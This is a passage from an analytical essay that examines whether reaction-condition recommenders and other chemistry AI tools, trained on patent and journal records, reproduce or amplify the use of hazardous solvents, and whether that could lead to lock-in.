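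The most common solvents, THF and dichloromethane, stayed at about the same frequency over the decade, although Jessop and colleagues had hoped to see a large change. This agrees with York's result and comes from European patents, which makes it a useful check if York's data are American. It is weaker evidence, however, because it covers ten years instead of forty and the project did not sort the solvents into hazard classes. Use of the less common solvents could have shifted while use of THF and dichloromethane stayed steady.

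Jessop and colleagues also warned about patent dates. A patent has several, none necessarily close to the day of the experiment, and it is published well after the synthesis. A delay of a few years would hardly matter for a trend over four decades, since it shifts the whole trend later. It matters more for recent years, because the latest patents reflect solvent choices made several years earlier.

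### What journals show

*Chlorinated Solvents*, by Jordan, Stoy and Sneddon, offers a comparison based on journal papers instead of patents. It counts solvents in the first two issues of the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* from 2009 and the first two from 2019. Sneddon, who worked at GSK at the time, also co-wrote the York study, so the comparison is not fully independent of it.

The two issues from 2009 contained 3,282 reactions. Chlorinated solvents accounted for 19% that year and 18% in 2019. Nearly all of this was dichloromethane, which fell from about 18% to 16.6%. Jordan and colleagues describe the 2009 total as a share of reactions and the 2019 total as a share of solvents, so the one-point difference may not mean anything. They were surprised to find so little change in a decade when drug companies had been urging chemists to choose safer solvents.

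The result supports York's claim of a flat trend, at least for chlorinated solvents in medicinal chemistry. It also shows that dichloromethane cannot explain all of York's 60%. If patents resembled the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* in 2019, chlorinated solvents would make up less than a third of the hazardous total, and replacing them all with recommended solvents would reduce the hazardous share from 60% to 42%. Most of the other hazardous solvents would have to be ones such as DMF, which is popular with medicinal chemists, unless the study used a guide that also classes THF as hazardous.

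Solvent use varies greatly with the type of chemistry. Jordan and colleagues also examined 8,441 reactions in one 2019 issue of *Angewandte Chemie*, which publishes chemistry of all kinds. The chlorinated solvent 1,2-dichloroethane featured in 10% of those reactions, whereas it made up about 1% of the total in the medicinal journal. In *Organic Process Research & Development*, where chemists report on scaling up reactions for manufacture, chlorinated solvents made up only about 10% of solvents in 2019, roughly half the medicinal chemists' share. The journal's rules may contribute to this. Since 2012 its editors have required authors who use strongly undesirable solvents, such as chloroform, to analyse the alternatives or justify the choice.

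Researchers from Pfizer and GSK surveyed the same journal in more detail for the years 1997 to 2012. The survey covered 388 papers, according to *OPRD solvent survey* (2015), a chemist's blog post about it. Chlorinated solvents declined, but 1,4-dioxane, another solvent of concern in the survey, became more common. The chemist attributes this increase to its popularity in Suzuki and Buchwald reactions, two widely used methods for joining molecules with a palladium catalyst.

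At large scale, however, the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Survey of Solvent Use* found that dioxane and diethyl ether disappeared from processes above 100 kg, and that the use of DMF and n-hexane fell greatly. Of the newer solvents it tracked, only 2-methyltetrahydrofuran increased significantly. Dioxane was becoming more common in the journal as a whole while disappearing from the largest processes reported there, so a count that ignored scale would have shown only the increase.

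### A flat total can hide two improvements

The rise of dioxane also suggests another possible explanation for York's flat trend. If chemists run more of the reactions that usually need a hazardous solvent, the overall trend can stay flat even if they choose better solvents for every kind of reaction.

In an invented example, an early set of 100 reactions has 80 amide couplings, 40 of which use hazardous solvents, and 20 palladium-catalysed couplings, all of which do. A recent set of 100 has 50 of each type, with hazardous solvents used in 20 of the amide couplings and 40 of the palladium couplings. The share using hazardous solvents has fallen from 50% to 40% for amide couplings and from 100% to 80% for palladium couplings, but the total is 60 in both sets.

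York's headline figures are totals for all reactions, so they cannot rule this out. The reason for a flat total doesn't change how much hazardous solvent is in use, but it matters for York's warning, because a tool that recommends conditions has to choose a solvent for one particular reaction. In the invented example, a tool trained on the recent amide couplings would learn safer solvent choices than the flat total suggests.

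### Counting reactions and measuring litres

A reaction counts once whether a chemist runs it in 20 ml of solvent or a factory runs it in 10,000 litres. Patents contain many laboratory-scale reactions because companies usually file early, when they have made small amounts of many compounds and do not know which will become a product. The following numbers are again invented. Each set contains 98 laboratory reactions, which use 0.1 litres of solvent each, and two factory processes, which use 10,000 litres each.

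| | Earlier set | Recent set |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reactions in a hazardous solvent | 58 of 98 | 59 of 98 |
| Factory processes in a hazardous solvent | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Hazardous share of all reactions | 60% | 60% |
| Volume of hazardous solvent | 20,005.8 litres | 10,005.9 litres |

If one of two factories using a hazardous solvent switches to a safer one, and one more laboratory chemist chooses a hazardous solvent, the share of reactions using hazardous solvents stays the same but the volume used halves. If both factories instead keep their solvents and make twice as many batches, the volume doubles and the share still doesn't change. Reaction records do not include how often anyone repeats a process.

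Some companies have made large cuts in solvent use that would hardly show in a count. Jordan and colleagues report that Pfizer's drug discovery laboratories used 1,150 kg of chloroform in the last quarter of 2007 and 21 kg in the same quarter of 2008, a fall of 98%. But chloroform was only 0.04% of the solvents in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* in 2009, so even its complete disappearance would not have been noticeable in the total. At GSK's pilot plant, dichloromethane dropped from the third most popular solvent to the eighth between 2000 and 2005. Both companies have active programmes to replace solvents, and others may have done less.

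Jordan and colleagues argue that laboratories doing early research are the main users of chlorinated solvents, because early reactions are more dilute and need more purification, and process chemists reduce the amount of solvent as a drug approaches the market. If so, patents describe the stage where the problem is greatest. But the argument is strongest for the amount of solvent per kilogram of product. A factory can use far less per kilogram than a laboratory and still use more in total, because it makes much more product.

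National statistics measure quantities directly but don't show which reactions used the solvents. Schwan, Kleoff and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chlorine*, report that German manufacturers used 222,000 tonnes of chlorine in 2017 to make chlorinated methanes, the family that includes dichloromethane and chloroform. That figure covers both the chlorinated methanes used as solvents and those used as raw material for tetrafluoroethylene, the building block of Teflon, without separating them.

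Emissions are even harder to infer from patents. If two factories ran the same reaction in the same amount of dichloromethane, their reaction records would be identical, even if one recovered nearly all of the solvent and the other let much of it evaporate. Estimating the harm would require knowing how much each plant buys, recycles, burns and loses to the air, and patent applicants have no reason to include any of this.

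Much chemistry never appears in patents. University chemists publish mostly in journals, where the mix of solvents can be quite different, as the frequent use of 1,2-dichloroethane in *Angewandte Chemie* shows. Manufacturers can keep a process secret instead of patenting it. If a company patents a drug with a laboratory procedure in dichloromethane, and its engineers later develop a factory process in ethyl acetate but don't publish it, the public record will show only the dichloromethane.

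## How a synthesis tool comes to suggest a solvent

The York study's second premise is that tools trained on reaction records suggest the solvents common in those records. Whether this is true depends on the tool. Some predict a solvent from past records or copy one from a similar reaction, while general language models draw on a much wider range of text.

### Four kinds of tool

Route planners influence the solvent only through the reactions they choose. The ASKCOS suite that Tu and colleagues describe includes a model that ranks templates, which are patterns of bond changes that software has extracted from published reactions. The suite applies the best templates to the target, discards implausible results, and sorts the remaining starting materials by complexity and whether a chemist can buy them. Some route planners, such as the commercial program Synthia, rely on rules compiled by human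 experts instead of reaction statistics.

York's premise best fits condition recommenders, since they name a solvent for each reaction. *Data-driven recommendation of agents, temperature, and equivalence ratios for organic synthesis* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes QUARC, a recommender trained on reactions from patents. QUARC first predicts a set of "agents", meaning solvents, catalysts and other additives, and then the temperature and the amount of each substance.

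Lookup systems search a database for similar past reactions and reuse their conditions. One version of HiRes, the system from Sathyanarayana and colleagues, finds the ten most similar reactions and scores each solvent by the share of them that used it. If six used dichloromethane, it scores 60%. The system then averages these scores with a trained model's prediction. The most accurate version of HiRes uses the 31 most similar reactions and no separate prediction. *From What to Why* (2025) describes a broader search, in which a past reaction qualifies if it is of the same type as the new one or has similar reactants or products. The system does not score these matches at first, so a reaction in a rare solvent can become a candidate by the same criteria as one in a common solvent. Later steps choose among up to 5,000 candidates.

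General language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from many sorts of text, probably including solvent guides and safety data as well as recipes. They also follow instructions, so their suggestions depend partly on the request. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) includes a typical request, in which the model must act as an expert chemist and choose the ligand, base, solvent, temperature and concentration for a palladium-catalysed reaction, with the aim of maximising a stand-in for yield. The model proposes five experiments in each of ten rounds and can choose only from a fixed list of options, so whoever wrote the list decided which solvents were available. Results from earlier rounds can also outweigh any preference the model acquired in training.

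Developers can also combine these kinds of tools, as ASKCOS does. Sun and colleagues suggest that a language model could call QUARC for precise conditions.

### From a reaction record to a suggestion

To train a condition recommender, a developer must first turn each reaction into numbers. A common method is the molecular fingerprint, a long row of ones and zeros showing which small fragments a molecule contains. One version of QUARC joins a fingerprint of the reactants to a fingerprint of the product. For the amide coupling described earlier, the reactant half would indicate an acid and an amine, and the product half would indicate an amide.

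A neural network then converts this row into a score z for every solvent on a fixed list. In the simplest design, which predicts one solvent per reaction, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(s | R) = exp(z_s) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here p(s | R) is the probability the model assigns to solvent s for reaction R, and the sum runs over all solvents on the list.

At first these probabilities are close to random. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the records:

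L = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(s_i | R_i)

N is the number of records, R_i is the reaction in record i, and s_i is the solvent the chemist used. A record that lists dichloromethane adds 0.11 to the sum before averaging if the model gave dichloromethane a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model gave it 0.1.

The formula has no term for hazard. If the model gives dichloromethane a probability of 0.1 and ethyl acetate 0.8, the penalty is 2.30, even if the reaction would work just as well in ethyl acetate. The penalty would be the same if the model had given the 0.8 to benzene.

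Over many records, this pushes the model towards the frequencies in its data. Take an invented reaction A, which chemists have run in dichloromethane 45% of the time, DMF 25%, ethyl acetate 20% and 2-methyltetrahydrofuran 10%. If the model cannot tell these records apart, its average loss is

L = −(0.45 log p₁ + 0.25 log p₂ + 0.20 log p₃ + 0.10 log p₄)

where p₁ to p₄ are its probabilities for the four solvents in that order. The loss is lowest, at about 1.26, when the probabilities equal the recorded shares. A model that swapped the probabilities of dichloromethane and ethyl acetate would make a safer first suggestion, but its loss would rise to about 1.46, and further training would push it back.

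Actual systems use more elaborate versions of this. HiRes treats each solvent as a separate yes-or-no question, so more than one can be right for the same reaction. QUARC chooses its agents one at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. Both still take their right answers from the records.

This kind of training also doesn't reward a high yield. Sun and colleagues aim to find conditions that give a "non-negligible yield", and they leave finding the best conditions to experiments. A solvent that gave a 50% yield in one patent counts as a correct answer for that record, even if another solvent would have given 90%.

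Two other features of QUARC make it less likely to suggest a new solvent. It represents each agent as a separate item on a list, with nothing to indicate that two of them are similar. A chemist knows that 2-methyltetrahydrofuran can often replace THF, but the model has to learn the uses of each solvent from that solvent's records. The developers also removed any agent with fewer than 50 occurrences, leaving 1,376. This sensibly removes errors and oddities, but it also keeps the model from suggesting a new, safer solvent until enough patents have used it. Models that write out the structure of each agent, instead of choosing from a list, can in principle propose one that is not in their data.

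In the last step, QUARC ranks complete recipes. It combines each of the ten most probable sets of agents with two temperatures, two predictions of the reactant amounts and two of the agent amounts, which gives 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 recipes. It sorts these by a confidence score that combines the model's probabilities. The developers tuned the weights in this score to make the recipes match the patents as often as possible, so the ranking also follows the patent records.

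### When a tool amplifies hazardous solvents

A model can learn the recorded shares perfectly and still suggest hazardous solvents more often than chemists have used them, because a user who asks for the best answer always gets the most probable solvent. It can also suggest them less often. In the table below, reaction B is another invented example, and the classes come from CHEM21.

| Solvent | Class | Records of reaction A | Records of reaction B |
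|---|---|---|---|
| Dichloromethane | Hazardous | 45% | 30% |
| DMF | Hazardous | 25% | 30% |
| Ethyl acetate | Recommended | 20% | 40% |
| 2-Methyltetrahydrofuran | Problematic | 10% | 0% |
| **Total hazardous** | | **70%** | **60%** |

For reaction A, the tool always suggests dichloromethane first, so the hazardous share rises from 70% in the records to 100% in the first suggestions. Most records of reaction B also use hazardous solvents, but they are split between two, which leaves ethyl acetate as the most common single solvent. The tool therefore suggests ethyl acetate first, and the hazardous share falls from 60% in the records to zero in the first suggestions.

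The overall effect depends on how often chemists ask about each reaction. Let a be the fraction of requests that concern reaction A, with the rest concerning reaction B. The hazardous share is then (60 + 10a)% in the corresponding records and 100a% in the first suggestions. The tool amplifies hazardous solvents only if 100a is greater than 60 + 10a, so a must be above two thirds. If chemists ask about the two reactions equally often, the share falls from 65% in the records to 50% in the suggestions.

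Amplification therefore depends on how the hazardous share is divided among solvents and reaction types, which can't be determined from the York study's total of more than 60%. If chemists always used hazardous solvents for the types that made up 60% of reactions, and never for the rest, the tool's first suggestions would reproduce the 60% without amplifying it.

The way a tool presents its results also matters. If it lists three solvents instead of one, ethyl acetate appears on the list for both reactions, but the other two solvents on each list are hazardous. A tool that picked a solvent at random, weighted by the probabilities, would reproduce the original 70% and 60%.

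The University of York predicts that the tools "will systematically favour" hazardous solvents. For condition recommenders, this is reasonable to expect if it means that most suggestions will be hazardous because most records are, though reaction B shows it is not certain. If the prediction is that the tools will be more biased than the records, it needs evidence about individual reaction types.

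There is some evidence of amplification in temperature predictions. More than half of the temperatures in QUARC's data were around room temperature, between 20 and 30 °C. Sun and colleagues found that one of their models predicted temperatures in this range too often, which they attribute mainly to the imbalance in the data. A model could also predict the dominant solvent for a reaction type too often, but temperature usually has a single dominant value, while several solvents are commonly used for most reactions.

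Developers can also weaken the effect without thinking about hazard at all. Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, gave rare classes of solvent extra weight when training some of their models, so that the common ones would not dominate. If the weight is 1 divided by a solvent's share of the whole collection, the best probabilities for reaction A are no longer the recorded ones. Suppose dichloromethane makes up 30% of all solvents in the collection, DMF 20%, ethyl acetate 10% and 2-methyltetrahydrofuran 2%. The model will then favour the solvent with the highest ratio of the two shares:

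- dichloromethane: 45 ÷ 30 = 1.5
- DMF: 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25
- ethyl acetate: 20 ÷ 10 = 2
- 2-methyltetrahydrofuran: 10 ÷ 2 = 5

The first suggestion changes from a hazardous solvent to a problematic one, although the data are the same. The weights would favour a rare hazardous solvent just as strongly.

### How much the tools add to popularity

If a tool only repeated the most common conditions, premise 2 would be straightforwardly true. Researchers can test for this with a popularity baseline, a rule that always suggests the conditions most often recorded for a given type of reaction. If a trained model does no better than this rule, it has learned little beyond which conditions are popular.

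Beker and colleagues ran such a test on Suzuki couplings, which are palladium-catalysed reactions. In each reaction, at least one of the two partners was a heterocycle (a ring containing an atom other than carbon). They took 16,748 reactions from Reaxys, a commercial database, and left patents out of the main test because they are not peer reviewed. They sorted the solvents into six broad classes and trained several neural networks to predict the class from the two molecules being joined. Each network trained on 80% of the data and predicted the other 20%, and the team repeated this with different splits.

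With one guess per reaction, the popularity rule always chose a mixture of water and an ether, and it was right for 29.8% of reactions. The standard networks were right for 42% to 52%, depending on how the team represented the molecules. With three guesses, the rule was right for 75.5% and the networks for 77% to 81%. For the base, another ingredient of the reaction, the rule was right for 76.8% with one guess and the networks for 75% to 81%.

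Beker and colleagues conclude that the models did not perform significantly better than popularity. That fits the results for bases, and for solvents with three guesses, but it understates the results for the first guess at a solvent, where the networks beat popularity by 12 to 22 percentage points. Some of the more advanced networks may also have lost accuracy because of the extra weight on rare classes, which makes a model less likely to guess the common answer. The molecules therefore seem to contain some information about which solvent a chemist will use.

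The models learned less about which conditions work better. The team found 316 pairs of reactions that joined the same two molecules under different conditions, with yields more than 10% apart. Random guessing would pick the higher-yielding reaction in about 50% of pairs. Choosing the more popular conditions did so in 43.7%, and three published models did so in 35.4%, 47.0% and 51.3%. Popularity was therefore no sign of a better yield in this set. Beker and colleagues suggest that chemists often choose conditions by looking up what others have used, and that habit and what the laboratory has in stock also influence the choice. They write that "Chemistry often propagates its own practices/routines", a feedback loop that can occur without AI.

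The team also repeated the test on 5,434 patented Suzuki couplings, this time predicting the base and solvent together. The popularity rule was right for 29.8%, one published model for 26.4% and another for 46.3%. The team doubts that even the 46.3% result means much, because their spot check suggested that up to half of the patent records might contain errors.

More recent systems have larger datasets and cover many types of reaction. Sathyanarayana and colleagues tested HiRes on 68,075 patented reactions that it had not trained on. The table shows how often each method's first suggestion matched the recorded solvent.

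| Method | Correct first suggestion |
|---|---|
| Most common solvent overall | 15.6% |
| Most common solvent for the reaction template | 38.7% |
| Solvent of the most similar reactions, by fingerprint | 44.3% |
| Three earlier condition recommenders | 50.2–50.4% |
| HiRes, trained prediction only | 50.9% |
| HiRes, trained prediction and lookup | 52.0% |
| HiRes, lookup only | 53.4% |

Much of the accuracy comes from knowing the template. Always choosing the template's most common solvent gives the right answer for about 39% of the test reactions, almost three quarters as many as the best system. For the other 61% or so, the chemist used a different solvent, which shows how varied chemists' choices are. A tool that always suggested the most common solvent would hide much of that variety, which could help or hurt depending on which solvents it hid.

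QUARC's developers used a stricter popularity rule. They divided reactions into more than 1,500 classes, counting a Suzuki coupling with a bromide separately from one with a chloride, and suggested the most common conditions in each class. They compared their trained models with this rule and with a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the conditions of the most similar reaction in the class. To prevent near-identical reactions from the same patent from appearing in both the training and test sets, they assigned each patent to only one set. The final test covered 133,993 reactions, and a recipe counted as correct only if its agents, temperature and amounts all matched.

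Sun and colleagues describe the gains from their models as "modest" but consistent across the four tasks. When predicting agents, their graph-based model improved most on the popularity rule in reactions that attach nitrogen to an aromatic ring, which are sensitive to conditions and usually need optimising. The popularity rule did well for reductions and for removing protecting groups, where a few reliable procedures suit most molecules.

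For making amides, the best model was only slightly better than copying. Sun and colleagues compared it with the nearest-neighbour rule, leaving out reactions for which neither found the recorded recipe in ten attempts. The model's win rate was between 54% and 59%, compared with 80% to 90% for the Sonogashira reaction, another palladium-catalysed coupling. For the amide coupling in the earlier example, QUARC's answer will therefore be only a slightly better guess at what the patent reported than the recipe from the most similar patent.

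These results weaken premise 2 less than they might seem to. A model that beats a popularity baseline is better at predicting what chemists did. If chemists used dichloromethane for one group of amides and ethyl acetate for another, the better model will learn the difference, and so may suggest recommended solvents more often than the popularity rule would. But a model with a perfect score would reproduce every hazardous choice in the test set.

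Premise 2 also depends on where the records come from. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained their models on AstraZeneca's electronic laboratory notebooks instead of patents. The models' first three suggestions included the correct set of added chemicals about 90% of the time. If a company has already persuaded its chemists to use safer solvents, a model trained on its notebooks should reflect that. Genheden and colleagues also found that the chemicals in use changed strongly over time, so a model trained on old data becomes less useful and needs regular retraining. Chemists' habits do change for at least this reaction, though perhaps more in their choice of catalysts and bases than of solvents.

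### Language models and the yield

*RxnOptBench* (2026) tests language models in a different way. It uses 552 tables from 232 papers published in 2025, in which chemists reported trying the same reaction under several conditions. In the hardest multiple-choice task, the model has to pick the best complete set of conditions from a table. Random guessing would be right 17.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the 12 models tested, was right 36.8% of the time, while three models specialised in chemistry were right between 20.5% and 23.6% of the time.

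Because the tables include measured results for the alternatives, popularity alone earns nothing here. The score for each set of conditions is

effective yield = yield × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

where each f is the fraction of the product that has the desired form, for three ways in which a reaction can produce the wrong form of a molecule. If a paper doesn't report one of them, its factor is 1. The benchmark then divides each result by the best one in the table.

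Suppose a reaction gives a 90% yield in dichloromethane and 87% in ethyl acetate, with no unwanted forms. A model that picks ethyl acetate receives a partial score of 87 ÷ 90 = 0.97, but its answer counts as wrong in the accuracy figures. A chemist following CHEM21 might accept a yield three percentage points lower to avoid dichloromethane. *RxnOptBench* acknowledges that its score is "not intended to encode every chemical objective or chemist preference".

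Training a language model on this score would reward yield instead of habit. That could stop the model from favouring a popular but mediocre solvent, but the score still wouldn't penalise a hazardous one that works well. The earlier prompt, which asked a model to maximise a stand-in for yield, has the same omission. In both cases the omission is easy to see and change, because a user can ask a language model for a recommended solvent. Neither test shows whether the model would then choose well.

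### What the tests leave uncounted

None of these tests includes a count of how many suggested solvents are hazardous, which would be the most direct evidence for premise 2. Beker and colleagues and the HiRes and QUARC developers measured how often their models' suggestions matched the records, and *RxnOptBench* measures yield and selectivity.

In their 2022 review, *Software tools for green and sustainable chemistry*, Derbenev, Dowden and colleagues found that software for predicting reaction conditions did not assess how green they were, and that route planners such as ASKCOS offered no overall analysis of greenness. The one exception they name is work by Christensen and colleagues, who used a neural network to predict a solvent for each step of a proposed route and then scored how green those solvents were. That is close to the missing count, but its purpose was to evaluate routes.

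A model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it suggests hazardous solvents more or less often than chemists used them. Suppose chemists ran 60 of 100 reactions in hazardous solvents and 40 in others, and a model that makes one suggestion per reaction matches the record 53 times, about as often as HiRes. If the matches include all 40 reactions in other solvents and 13 in hazardous ones, and every mismatch is a safer solvent, only 13% of the suggestions are hazardous. If every match and every mismatch is a hazardous solvent, 100% are. A real model is unlikely to be near either extreme, but its share of hazardous suggestions could still be above or below 60%.

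A researcher could measure this without much difficulty by running a condition recommender on patents it had not seen, classifying the recorded and suggested solvents with the same guide, and comparing the share of hazardous solvents in each set for each type of reaction. QUARC's code and trained models are public, although its patent data require a commercial licence. It would help to count the first suggestion and the first few separately, since the two counts can give quite different answers, as reactions A and B show.

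### One current case: Molecule.one

AI systems have also begun to develop new reactions, some of which use hazardous solvents. Molecule.one's home page, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, describes a Chan–Lam coupling that OpenAI announced in June 2026. The reaction uses copper to join a nitrogen atom to an aromatic ring. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 and Molecule.one's system, Maria, picked the research area, generated and rated proposals, and ran the experiments in Molecule.one's automated laboratory. The reaction runs in a mixture of DMA and diglyme at 60 °C for 18 hours.

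DMA, or N,N-dimethylacetamide, is a close relative of DMF. Diglyme is an ether with a high boiling point. European labelling rules require both to carry the warning for substances presumed to harm human reproduction, the same category as DMF, so all three are hazardous under CHEM21's formula.

This is the kind of result we would expect if York's warning is right, but it cannot show that patent data caused the choice. GPT-5.4 is a general language model, so patents are at most part of its training data. Maria also has another source, a dataset that Molecule.one says it generated in its own laboratory under the system's direction. According to the home page, the AI systems chose the research area. The page doesn't mention who chose the solvents, and people may have decided which ones to stock.

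The equipment may also explain the choice of solvents. Molecule.one's laboratory runs reactions in microlitre volumes, which evaporate quickly. Ethyl acetate boils at 77 °C, so keeping a few microlitres of it at 60 °C for 18 hours would require a very good seal. DMA and diglyme both boil above 160 °C, and may have been used simply because they stay in the well. If so, the reaction might work in a safer solvent at a larger scale.

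We also can't tell from one published success how often such systems choose hazardous solvents. Molecule.one has since reported another new process, developed with Google DeepMind (*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*), so researchers may eventually be able to count such choices across many projects. Even then, they would need a comparison to identify the cause. They could give the same task to two versions of a system, one with patent data and one without, and let both choose from the same solvents. They could also give the task to chemists working without AI on the same equipment. If those chemists chose DMA and diglyme too, there would be little reason to blame the training data.

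## When repeated suggestions would become lock-in

A tool that mostly suggests hazardous solvents does not cause lock-in by itself, because chemists can ignore it or might have chosen the same solvents anyway. The York study's third premise is that chemists follow the suggestions and that the results enter later training data. How much lock-in this would cause depends on what the term means and how often each step happens.

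### Lock-in in economics

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled people choosing between rival technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. A small early lead, perhaps due to chance, makes one technology more attractive, so more people adopt it and the lead grows. The economy can end up with an inefficient technology that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge. In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) found that the outcome can be inefficient even if every individual choice is perfectly rational.

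The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) discussed in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Typists learned on QWERTY machines, so employers bought them, which gave the next typists a reason to learn the same layout. *Path Dependence* gives a similar example from railways, where a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* explains that it makes sense to keep an old technology unless the long-term gain from a new one exceeds the cost of switching. Some people deny that QWERTY is worse than other layouts. If they are right, typists are not locked in to an inferior layout, just as chemists are not locked in to a toxic solvent when no safer one works for their reaction.

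Solvents only partly fit Arthur's model. Dichloromethane does benefit from its popularity, since more procedures use it and most laboratories already stock it. Synthesis tools such as QUARC can add to this advantage by leaving out rarely recorded solvents.

AiZynthFinder, AstraZeneca's open-source route planner, also tends to use well-documented reactions. The company's own version has about 180,000 reaction templates, but Saigiridharan, Hassen and colleagues (2024) found in *AiZynthFinder 4.0* that its routes for compounds designed by AstraZeneca's chemists used only 10% of them. The templates in those routes typically had a little over 100 past examples, although most templates in the model have very few. The developers are considering raising the minimum number of examples per template from 10 to 30, which would exclude more rare templates.

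A chemist can switch to ethyl acetate even if no one else does, so lock-in among solvents should be weaker than in classic cases such as railway gauge, where one railway's switch depends on others switching too.

Lock-in develops over time, and exists only if past choices keep chemists from switching to a better solvent when they otherwise would. Habit, biased data and amplification can all contribute to lock-in, but each is different from it. A chemist who uses dichloromethane because it worked last time has a habit, which one good experiment with another solvent may end. Biased data have no effect until someone uses them, and amplification can occur in a single suggestion.

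### From a suggestion to the next training set

In the loop York describes, chemists consult a tool, accept the solvent it suggests, and publish or patent the result, which a developer then uses to train the tool. Researchers have measured how many scientists use AI, and developers have described what they train their tools on. But nobody appears to have published measurements of how often chemists accept a suggested solvent, or of how many of the resulting reactions reach a training set, so York's argument depends on assumptions about both.

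Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that nearly half of the scientists they surveyed use some form of AI every day, and that they use specialised scientific models about as much as coding assistants. The survey covered 637 researchers in the US and UK, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Not all of them were chemists, and "some form of AI" includes a chatbot that helps to write a paper. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% the year before, though only 27% believed they had adequate training.

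Within chemistry, the best usage figures are for route planners. *AiZynth impact on medicinal chemistry practice at AstraZeneca* (Shields and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company automatically runs AiZynthFinder on every compound its chemists design, more than 5,000 a month. Because the searches are automatic, this figure does not show how many chemists read the results. Tu and colleagues report that ASKCOS has assisted hundreds of chemists, but that total covers the whole suite, not just the module that recommends solvents.

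Others think AI has had less influence on chemistry. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, wrote in *Making Claude a chemist* (June 2026) that AI "still remains largely aspirational" in the field. In Chemistry World's *Slow march of the retrosynthesis robots*, the columnist has also become less optimistic about retrosynthesis software and describes it as held back by biased and incomplete data.

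Shields and colleagues report that AstraZeneca has made compounds using some or all of the steps in routes that AiZynthFinder suggested. But a chemist can accept a suggested step and still choose the solvent from memory.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT, in fields that included chemistry. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. We can't conclude that they accepted the answers to the other two thirds, since a chemist who dislikes a suggested solvent can use a different one without telling the chatbot.

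Even a complete record of suggestions and solvents used would not show whether the tool changed chemists' choices, because they may have intended to use the suggested solvents anyway. A company could test this by hiding the suggested solvent for a random half of requests. If chemists used a hazardous solvent in 55 of 100 reactions with the suggestion and 50 of 100 without it, the tool would account for five of the 55, even if its suggestions matched the chemists' choices in many more.

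The next step toward lock-in is publication. Most new compounds come from medicinal chemists, who make thousands per drug project in amounts of up to 50 g, according to slides by Genheden (2024), *Paradigm shift in synthesis planning*. If a company patents many of these compounds, one project could add many records. A typical record has no field for whether software suggested the solvent, so nobody can identify the tool's influence afterwards.

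Finally, a developer has to update the tool, which may take years. The version of ASKCOS that Tu and colleagues described in 2025 still included a route model trained in 2016. Its standard condition recommender had not changed since its first publication, although a newer one was in development. Lookup tools can avoid this delay, but a trained model may keep reflecting chemists' old habits after those habits have changed.

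### How chemists copy precedent

Chemists already copy one another without software. The best evidence comes from inorganic chemistry. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examined how chemists choose amines for growing metal oxide crystals. Of the 415 amines found in 5,010 published structures, 70 (17%) appeared in 79% of the structures. This distribution is consistent with a "rich get richer" process, in which chemists pick an amine because others have used it.

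The popular amines might have worked better, so the team tested this. They chose 55 commercially available amines that did not differ significantly in cost. Of these, 27 were popular and 28 were rare or absent in the published structures. The team ran 548 experiments, about ten with each amine, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random within sensible limits. At least one experiment produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the other 28 (75%). This difference could be due to chance, so there was no sign that popular amines worked better.

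Jia and colleagues then trained models to predict whether an experiment would succeed. A model trained on 467 experiments that people had chosen correctly predicted the outcomes of 69% of 110 new ones. A model trained on 370 random experiments was right for 79%. The two models disagreed on 23 of the new experiments. The model trained on human choices predicted failure for all 23 and was wrong about 16 of them. The team wrote in Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper* that the models tended to inherit the biases in their data.

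This supports York's argument because a model trained on people's habits may underrate unfamiliar options as well as repeat familiar ones, and a chemist who trusts it will not try the experiment that would prove it wrong. But the study was about amines and crystals, not solvents, and a popular choice can also be a good one. Jia and colleagues mention polyethylene glycol, an additive for growing protein crystals, which appears in 36% of the entries in a large database. Its true success rate is 59%, so chemists may be using it too little. Dichloromethane is also popular partly for good practical reasons. The study shows that popularity can be unrelated to success, but each solvent and reaction would need its own test.

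### A simple model of the loop

The effect of a tool over time depends on how many chemists follow it and what the others do. In the following model, p is the share of reactions that use a hazardous solvent in one round, and p′ is the share in the next:

p′ = (1 − a)(1 − d)p + a·p₀

A fraction a of reactions follows a tool, and a share p₀ of its suggestions are hazardous. In the remaining reactions, chemists start from the field's latest practice and cut the hazardous share by a proportion d. All the numbers here are invented. Let p and p₀ both start at 0.6, with a = 0.3 and d = 0.05, and suppose that nobody retrains the tool. The first round gives

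p′ = 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.399 + 0.18 = 0.579

Without the tool, the result would have been 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the tool makes little difference at first. But the tool adds 0.18 in every round, while the improvement by other chemists shrinks as p falls. The share stops falling when p′ = p, at 0.18 ÷ (1 − 0.665) ≈ 0.54, whereas without the tool it would keep falling towards zero.

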